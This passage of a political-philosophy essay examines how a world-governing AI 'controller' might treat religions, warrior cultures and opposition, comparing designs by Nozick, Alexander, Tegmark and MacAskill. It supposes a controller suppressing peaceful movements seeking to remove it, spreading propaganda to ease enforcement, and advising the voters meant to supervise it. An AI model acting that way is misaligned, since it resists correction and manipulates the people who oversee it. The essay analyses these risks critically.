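The inequality above also leaves out the possibility that early restriction makes violence more likely. In 1889 Wovoka, a Paiute prophet in Nevada, taught that a dance would bring back the dead and the buffalo, and told his followers not to fight. The Ghost Dance spread to the Lakota, some of whom wore shirts they believed would stop bullets. Officials thought the Lakota were preparing for war. Valentine McGillycuddy, a former government agent among the Lakota, advised leaving the dancers alone. He pointed out that nobody sent the army when Seventh-day Adventists prepared for the Second Coming. The government sent troops anyway, and in December 1890 they killed at least 150 Lakota, many of them women and children, at Wounded Knee.

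Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. In *The Price of Freedom Denied*, Grim and Finke (2011) used data from nearly 200 countries and studied six of them in detail. They found that countries with more restrictions on religion had more violent religious persecution, contrary to the common view that governments must restrict religion to keep order. They had already tested whether regulating religion leads to persecution in *Religious persecution in cross-national context*, as an alternative to the theory that such violence comes from clashes between civilizations. In *Religion, state and terrorism*, Saiya (2016) argues that restrictions also make terrorism more likely, whether they fall on a minority religion or the majority's.

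Governments may also impose restrictions in response to violence, which would produce some of the same correlation. None of these governments had a controller's power. When a state declares a minority faith illegitimate, hostile neighbors may feel free to attack its members, but a controller could restrict the faith and still protect its members. It would have more trouble preventing resentment among the believers, and it might have to add restrictions to contain the anger that earlier ones had caused.

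A sufficiently thorough controller could probably keep order by force, and the findings don't rule this out. But they undermine the assumption that restraining a movement is the cautious choice, because when a controller is unsure about a movement, leaving it alone may be both less likely to lead to violence and less harmful to the culture.

### Cultures built around war

If the controller banned only fighting, most cultures could still revise everything else they do, and so would pass the main test of a living tradition. The fifth premise is stronger for cultures in which war is central to what people admire, such as the cattle-raiding Turkana.

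The Crow, a people of what is now Montana, once judged a man largely by his deeds in battle, such as touching an armed enemy or taking his weapon. By the late 1880s they were living on a reservation, and their wars with neighboring peoples had ended. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later told his biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened." The philosopher Jonathan Lear bases his book *Radical Hope* (2006) on this remark. He argues that without battles a Crow man could neither succeed nor fail as a warrior, so the standards by which he had understood his life no longer applied to anything he did.

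Peace was only one cause of this loss. The buffalo had disappeared, and the US government suppressed Crow ceremonies as well as Crow wars. The Crow also kept changing. In 1941 they took up the Sun Dance again after more than sixty years, with the help of a Shoshone teacher. Some also met the old standards while fighting in other people's wars. Joe Medicine Crow performed all four deeds required of a war chief while fighting in Germany in the Second World War, including stealing horses from German officers. A controller would prevent the wars in which the Crow could still perform these deeds.

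Other peoples have responded to a ban on fighting by creating new traditions. Missionaries brought cricket to the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, in the early twentieth century, partly as a substitute for war. The islanders painted themselves as warriors, put war magic on the bats and invented dances to celebrate each dismissal. They let any number of men play as long as the sides were equal.

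The Ilongot of the Philippines had a harder time. Older men told the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo that grief filled them with a rage they could relieve only by taking a head. After the government declared martial law in 1972, headhunting became too dangerous, and many Ilongot turned to evangelical Christianity. Some said the new religion helped them cope with grief now that they could no longer take heads. Although the ban forced the change, the Ilongot themselves chose what replaced headhunting.

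A tradition can even keep its warlike texts and argue about what they mean. In the Babylonian Talmud, rabbis debate whether a man may wear a sword on the Sabbath as an ornament. One cites a psalm that tells a hero to strap on his sword. Another objects that the verse is about the words of the Torah, and the reply is that a verse never loses its plain meaning.

So a ban on fighting can take away what a people values most and still leave them able to revise the rest of their culture. It does make one norm permanent, since the members can never decide to go back to war, and Lear's account is a reason not to treat this as a minor loss. But it would still be wrong to call the whole culture fossilized, especially when many members, like the Enga who had buried their relatives, wanted the fighting to stop.

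It would be worse if the ban grew to cover everything connected with war. Raiders learn their values from songs, initiations and the praise of their grandmothers, and an overcautious controller might want to regulate all of these. In the early 1920s, British officials in Kenya tried to abolish much of the Maasai system of warriorhood, including the separate villages where young warriors lived, and some of the warriors rioted. A controller that could stop every raid would not need to ban songs about raiding, although the songs might mean something different to singers who had never seen a raid.

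### A movement against the controller

A movement that wants to end the controller's rule is a special case, because the controller would not have to guess its aim. Its members might write, preach and refuse to cooperate, but never damage a machine or hurt anyone. If they succeeded, the guarantee of peace would end and war would become possible again. A controller could therefore classify entirely peaceful opposition as a threat to peace and suppress it, even if it understood the movement's aim correctly.

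Bostrom sees this danger in any world government. He writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, "it could be game over for political progress", because the rulers might never permit an experiment that could reveal a better way. Written promises would be weak protection. Finke and Mataic (2019) found in *Promises, Practices, and Consequences of Religious Freedom* that restrictions on religion had risen for twenty-five years, although most constitutions still promised religious freedom.

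Ordinary governments have another reason to be careful: their own soldiers may desert them. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, and police and soldiers were more likely to change sides. A controller's robots would not change sides unless their goals allowed it, so a movement could persuade nearly everyone on Earth and still lose.

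The controller would also lack the outsiders who often keep such disputes from turning violent. In Bromley and Melton's edited volume, Stuart Wright argues that conflict between states and religious movements is common but rarely ends in violence, partly because intermediate groups calm both sides and give the movement confidence that it has legal recourse. Bromley and Melton also mention the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American group whose growing tension with federal authorities ended in negotiation. The danger is greatest when each side comes to see the other as subversive. In a dispute with its opponents, the controller would be the police, the court and the injured party, and no independent body could make it negotiate.

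The controller could still protect its machines from sabotage, as it would protect a hospital, while letting people argue against it. Allowing this opposition would be easy if persuasion could not remove the controller, since the opposition would pose no threat, but opponents could then do no more than complain. If persuasion could remove the controller, the opposition would have a real political purpose, and the peace would last only as long as enough people wanted the controller to stay.

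A ban on opposition would be hard to confine to politics. Some churches would teach that no earthly power should be as great as the controller's, and some villages would refuse its schools and doctors for that reason. The controller would have to interpret their sermons to decide which of these groups belonged to the opposition. Believers who criticized the controller on religious grounds would then have to keep their theology within limits it accepted.

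## Fixed rules with free cultures: the proposed designs

If a controller can safely wait until somebody takes up weapons, the five-premise argument for early restraint fails, and the controller could enforce a few permanent rules while leaving everything else open. Several writers have imagined such worlds, some without AI in mind. They disagree about which rules should be permanent, and most say little about who could change them.

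### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill thinks some fixed rules are unavoidable. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him on a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. MacAskill argues that if nobody restrained competition between cultures, the ideologies that built the strongest armies and wanted to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others.

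MacAskill wants to use the time this provides for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life is. In an early description, included in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he imagined it lasting tens of thousands of years, with the risk of extinction close to zero. In his book, he writes of many centuries. Nobody would settle other stars or lock in values until the debate had ended. In the meantime, people would protect free speech, encourage political experiments and prevent smaller lock-ins.

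The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* reports that critics doubt humanity could remove nearly all existential risk without first making irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was meant for. Building a controller, for example, would settle much of the question of who should govern the world, even if the controller then gave people a thousand peaceful years to discuss it.

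MacAskill also suggests international norms or laws to keep any country from becoming too populous, and compares them to antitrust law. If the limit were 15 percent of the world's population, India and China would already exceed it, and a regulator would have to make them divide, send people abroad or have fewer children. The limit also wouldn't stop a religion from spreading across fifty countries. One advantage over a promise that no culture will ever shrink is that the limit restrains only the largest countries and lets the rest grow or decline.

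### Hanson's objection and some replies

Hanson considers the regulator more dangerous than the competition. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster if people let central organizations, or worldwide mobs, regulate it. He complains that MacAskill doesn't consider the risk that a power strong enough to enforce a long reflection could also impose its own values. He suspects that many people who favor such regulation are sure they know the best values and afraid that those values would lose, though he doesn't accuse MacAskill of this. He thinks more deliberation would probably do no harm, but doubts that experts' deliberation has changed values much so far.

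Hanson's objection is mainly a reason not to create such a power. Where a controller already exists, people already face the danger and need to know how to limit it. It may also be possible to regulate competition without judging values, much as a competition authority can block the merger of two breweries without judging their beer. But courts and a legislature can overrule that authority, while a controller might answer to nobody, so this reply depends on someone building limits into the controller.

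MacAskill says little about what such limits would look like. Schliesser criticizes him for this, arguing that anyone who wants values to stay open should study the practices and institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity. Robert Nozick, Scott Alexander and Max Tegmark have each described limits of this kind.

### Nozick's framework for utopias

Nozick, an American philosopher, published his design in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It begins with a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you like, with any people in it. Each of them can imagine another world and move there, as can the people in that one. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that a stable world is the best possible one by its own inhabitants' standards, so people with different standards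 will need different utopias. Nozick lists several dozen people, including Moses, Elizabeth Taylor, Wittgenstein and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. People may found communities, join those that will admit them, change them and leave. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes they can't settle peacefully, and enforces the right to leave. Nozick says this arrangement is equivalent to the minimal state, the only kind of state he thinks just.

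Nozick has a second argument for readers who believe that one society would be best for everybody. He says nobody knows enough to design it, and asks them to imagine cavemen planning the best society for all time. It is easier to set up a filter, in which people try many communities, abandon some and copy others. They can also revive a failed idea when conditions change, which biological evolution can't easily do with a lost mutation. This is cultural group selection by migration and imitation, without war. Nozick doesn't require anyone to innovate, and says people are "free to stagnate if they wish".

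Communities inside the framework don't have to be liberal. They may ban books or regulate sex, and a kibbutz may refuse to let a member opt out of sharing. Nozick recognizes that this is hard on someone whose community changes after they have lived in it for thirty years, since leaving is harder than not joining. He suggests that members sign a contract promising them compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure.

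Under that remedy, revising a tradition costs money. Suppose 160 of a community's 200 members want to change a rule, and the contract promises each of the 40 dissenters $20,000. Each supporter would have to pay $5,000. A rich community could afford this, but a poor one might keep a rule that four-fifths of its members no longer believed in.

Nozick leaves several problems open. He doesn't settle what a young woman owes if she leaves a community that paid for her training on the understanding that she would use it there. He thinks children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but he knows their parents may not want them to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

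### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, deals with some of these problems in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself. Religious conservatives found one community and social justice activists another. People who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. Most communities have a charter that states their ideals and form of government, and above them all is a united government, UniGov, with these powers:

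- It bans war, and each community contributes to an army whose only job is to stop invasions.
- It stops harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions.
- It prevents "memetic contamination", so no community may send another any media or goods that the other doesn't want.
- It gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave. If a community uses any coercion to keep someone, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".
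- It enforces strict laws on raising children, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities and how to reach them.
- It collects taxes, including an extra tax on people who move to a high-tax community for its schools and leave once their children have grown up.

Alexander first proposes that the extra tax go to the old community. He then considers a lesbian who escaped a Christian community that oppressed her, and suggests the money might go to UniGov instead.

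He also argues that free exit would restrain bad rulers, because a factory owner whose workers can all leave will have to treat them better. This argument is weaker in a world with a controller, because if machines can run the factory, the owner may want the workers to leave.

Alexander doubts that his design is practical. The real world has no empty archipelago, and people rarely leave even when they can. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, and many prefer Canada's policies to their own country's, but few move for political reasons because they have friends, families, jobs and houses where they are. He offers the Archipelago as a pure case for comparison, and hopes that subcultures and online groups can provide some of its benefits.

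A critic on LessWrong, in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, asks who would control UniGov's army and write its lessons, and points out that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. The critic also expects communities to keep splitting until each has one or two members, since anyone facing a punishment could sail away. The need to make a living would limit the splitting, but the critic adds that some people would then stay with rulers they hate because they need what the island produces.

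*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay sympathetic to Alexander, answers part of this by arguing that a central body should do very little. Its example of success is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would lose its credibility in Iran if activists used it to promote women's rights there. Its cautionary example is the US federal government, which began mainly with defense and a common economy and later took on health, education and welfare. The essay gives UniGov a single task, protecting the right to leave. But Alexander had already added five more in the course of his thought experiment, which supports the worry about growing mandates better than the US example does.

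### Tegmark's sectors

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) describes a dozen possible futures. In the one he calls "benevolent dictator", a superintelligent AI runs the world and has ended poverty and disease. It watches everyone through a bracelet or implant that can also punish them. It has divided the Earth into sectors so that people can live among others like themselves. There are sectors for knowledge, art, pleasure, games, wildlife and traditional farming, many "pious" sectors for different religions, and a prison sector.

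Universal rules forbid anyone in any sector to harm another person, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds local rules based on its own morals. The AI carries out every punishment, because a human who punished another would break the rule against harm. Except in the prison sector, anyone who breaks a local rule may choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to prison or leave forever, and if they leave, they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. The AI teaches all children that other sectors exist and that they may move to them.

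Tegmark doesn't recommend this world. Some people want more children than the AI allows, and some want more say over their society but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. More and more people move to the sectors that give them whatever they want, and many find their lives pleasant but meaningless. They have no reason to discover or invent anything, because the AI has already done it.

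### A heritage steward

The fourth design adds a budget for endangered cultures to a ban on war. Its controller, a heritage steward, would pay teachers, students and artists, as India's academy did for Kutiyattam, but on a larger scale. The budget addresses the complaint, which the other three designs mostly leave unaddressed, that a small culture may disappear under fair rules just because it started small.

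The steward has to decide which cultures qualify, and people will respond to its decision. Suppose it gives a million dollars a year to every culture with fewer than 10,000 members. A people of 12,000 would get nothing, but could get two million by registering as two peoples of 6,000. A people of 9,950 would lose its grant by welcoming fifty converts. Paying for each child whose parents choose lessons in the culture would avoid both problems, as long as the parents and teachers decide the content. Such a grant would help a tradition without guaranteeing its survival, because it would shrink as interest fell and end when no parents wanted the lessons.

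### The four designs compared

| Process | Design | Allowed | Blocked | What the default favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Nozick | Any change within a community | Forcing a change on other communities | Existing rules, where contracts promise compensation |
| | Archipelago | Any change within a community | Child-rearing that breaks UniGov's laws | The founders' charter |
| | Tegmark | New habits that fit a sector's rules | Breaking the sector's rules and staying unpunished | The AI's original themes |
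| | Steward | Any change, though some may cost a grant | Nothing directly | The version that qualified for money |
| Contact | Nozick | Trade, travel and preaching | Forced contact | Communities that people have already heard of |
| | Archipelago | As much as each community wants | Unwanted media and goods | Whoever decides what a community wants |
| | Tegmark | Fast travel between sectors | Return after banishment | Sectors that satisfy every wish |
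| | Steward | Most contact | Contact that a grant's terms rule out | Dominant cultures, less than without grants |
| Splitting | Nozick | Founding a community on land one can obtain | Seizing shared property | The side that holds the property |
| | Archipelago | Founding a community with enough supporters | Keeping dissenters by coercion | Groups that can live elsewhere |
| | Tegmark | Moving to another sector | Founding a sector without the AI | Existing sectors |
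| | Steward | Dividing a culture | Grants to unregistered groups | Groups small enough to qualify |
| Competition | Nozick | Persuasion, example and births | Conquest | Attractive communities, and those that are costly to leave |
| | Archipelago | Winning members who come willingly | War and unwanted persuasion | The capital, which admits everyone |
| | Tegmark | Attracting residents | Weapons, rival AIs and unlimited births | Pleasure |
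| | Steward | Winning members peacefully | Decline, if it keeps raising grants | Whichever culture is shrinking |

Some of these defaults come from small details. Alexander's compulsory lesson always begins with the capital, which he calls an "inoffensive, neutral option". If people undecided between several communities tend to pick the first one listed, that opening might move more of them than any law. In all the designs, splitting a community also depends on land. Under Nozick's, the two rites in the valley would still be arguing over their shrine, while under Alexander's, one of them would be offered a ship to settle elsewhere.

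### Themes and rules of conduct

Tegmark's sectors fix cultures more than Nozick's framework does, even though travel between sectors is easier than travel between Nozick's communities. A rule of conduct, such as a ban on force, governs how people treat each other, so an enforcer can apply it without knowing anyone's religion. A sector's theme governs the content of its culture, so to keep a pious sector pious, the AI must decide what its religion requires. A court faces the same difficulty when it makes rights conditional on a fixed description of a culture.

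Easy exit can even make the content more rigid. Suppose a pious sector has 1,000 residents, of whom 300 want women to lead prayers, which a local rule forbids. Each year a tenth of the remaining reformers break the rule and choose banishment. If nobody else comes or goes, after ten years about 105 reformers remain among 805 residents. Their share has fallen from 30 to 13 percent without anyone changing their mind. The economist Albert Hirschman argued more generally in 1970 that an organization can lose its most vocal critics if leaving is easy.

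Nozick's communities can lose their reformers this way too, since they may adopt strict rules and expel people. But the remaining members can still change those rules, while Tegmark describes no way for a sector's residents to change theirs. His AI created many of the sectors because its makers wanted it to value "the human diversity that exists today", so those sectors preserve a snapshot of culture in Waldron's sense. A religion founded two centuries later would need the AI to give it a sector.

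Vague rules about conduct can become rules about a culture's content. Alexander forbids the slightest coercion to keep someone in a community. The Amish shun people who leave after baptism, and if UniGov counted that as coercion, it would be rewriting Amish theology. A mother could presumably still cry and beg her daughter to stay, though Alexander's wording leaves this uncertain.

A controller may also influence a culture's content because that is the gentlest way to enforce a rule. Another of Tegmark's futures has a "Gatekeeper", an AI whose only goal is to prevent a second superintelligence with as little interference as possible. Tegmark imagines it first spreading ideas that praise human self-determination, and sabotaging researchers only if persuasion fails. Propaganda will often look like the best choice to a controller instructed to use the least force. A short list of rules for people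 would therefore also need a rule forbidding the controller to campaign for beliefs that make its job easier.

### Whether the rules are neutral

Supporters often argue that such frameworks favor no particular way of life. Bader defends a careful version of this claim. Nozick calls utopians who would force everyone into one pattern "imperialistic", and Bader points out that even they can have a community run on their own principles. The framework stops them only from conquering others. Bader admits that it still imposes an ideal on people who wanted a different framework, as any framework would. But it can satisfy everyone's wishes about their own community, because those wishes don't conflict.

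Many cultures, however, want something for or from other people. The Turkana raid their neighbors for cattle, and some religions have treated leaving the faith as a crime. Under a ban on force, these cultures would have to give up more than a village of potters would. The ban would also favor cultures that are good at persuasion or have large families whose members stay.

A right to leave helps some people more than others. A programmer can take her skills anywhere, but a Hutterite who leaves owns nothing, and people who hold a mountain sacred have to leave it behind. Bader notes that when moving is hard, people may stay in a community they consider far from the best. A low departure rate is therefore poor evidence that a culture satisfies its members, and a controller that judged communities by it would overrate those that are hardest to leave.

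Taxes are not neutral either. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses an objection by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks even a minimal state's taxes could keep communities that produce little surplus from surviving. The hut taxes of colonial Africa support his view, since they pushed many farmers into wage work far from home. A controller whose machines produced plenty might not need taxes. But Kukathas also argues that a state that guarantees exit ends up making further decisions, and plentiful production would not change that. He would prefer no state, which is not an option under a controller.

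The distribution of property when the framework begins also matters. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, argues that this century might lock in the distribution of resources as well as values. If the framework began by confirming everyone's present property, a people that had lost its land the year before would have the same right as everyone else to found communities, but no land to found them on.

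In reply to the charge of bias, Nozick argues that people who call a rule nonneutral are already assuming it is unfair, and that they should ask instead whether it has a justification apart from whom it helps. This is a good defense of the ban on force, which protects potters and raiders alike from being killed. It is less persuasive for UniGov's compulsory lesson, which protects children who might want to leave but also teaches every child that their parents' way of life is one option among others, which some parents believe is false.

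The long reflection is biased toward people who want to explore moral questions. A reviewer in Prospect agrees with MacAskill that people should promote a habit of moral exploration instead of betting on one morality. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that preserving a plurality of values is different from tolerating closed-minded people who don't want to explore. He draws on Kukathas, who thinks people's basic interest is in not having to take part in what they find repugnant, and that this matters more than being able to choose their own ends. On that view, a monastery that has settled its moral questions should be able to decline to take part in the long reflection.

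These rules can therefore be fairly justified and still affect cultures unequally. A controller that called them neutral without checking their effects would miss the cultures they were slowly weakening, and would have no reason to offer those cultures land or help with the costs of change.

### Who may change the rules

Nozick is the only one of the three writers who discusses amendment at any length. He thinks the framework "should be fixed as voluntary", so no majority could vote to force everyone into one way of life. He would leave the details open to improvement, including the form of the central authority, and suggests that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from one another. Individuals may still bind themselves, even into slavery, but they can't bind their children. If a whole generation signed its freedom away, the framework would start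 working again when their children came of age.

Alexander describes no way for his islanders to amend UniGov's powers, and Tegmark's dictator doesn't consult its subjects. A controller's makers could choose among three arrangements.

**Sunset clauses** make a rule expire unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar in 1789, when he argued that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years because the earth belongs to the living. James Madison answered that each expiry would bring a dangerous gap in authority. His reply is especially strong for a ban on war, since every state would know the date when it might need an army. If the ban came up for renewal every 25 years and had a 95 percent chance of being renewed each time, it would have a 13 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. With a 99 percent chance each time, it would have a 67 percent chance. A sunset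 clause can also fail to keep a rule temporary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

**Amendment by the communities** avoids a fixed date, but somebody has to decide how to count votes. One vote per community lets a group gain votes by splitting on paper, while one vote per person lets the largest cultures rewrite the rules for everyone. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution, and a similar double requirement would block both tactics. The requirement wouldn't help much if the controller also advised the voters, because the controller could then shape the majority meant to supervise it.

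**A ban on amendments** protects the rules from revision by ambitious majorities or by the controller itself, but it also makes the founders' mistakes permanent. The controller would still have to interpret words such as "force" and "coercion", and if nobody may amend the text, only the controller could change what the rules mean in practice.

Sunset clauses suit rules that can lapse without immediate danger, such as those on a steward's grants, population limits or the contents of compulsory lessons. Communities could amend the procedures for leaving a community and dividing property after different regions have tried different versions, as Nozick suggests. The ban on war needs the most protection, but it could remain amendable with a very high threshold, such as approval by three-quarters of all people and three-quarters of all communities.

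That threshold would also let a peaceful movement against the controller win lawfully. The controller would obey such a vote only if its makers had ranked another goal above keeping the peace.
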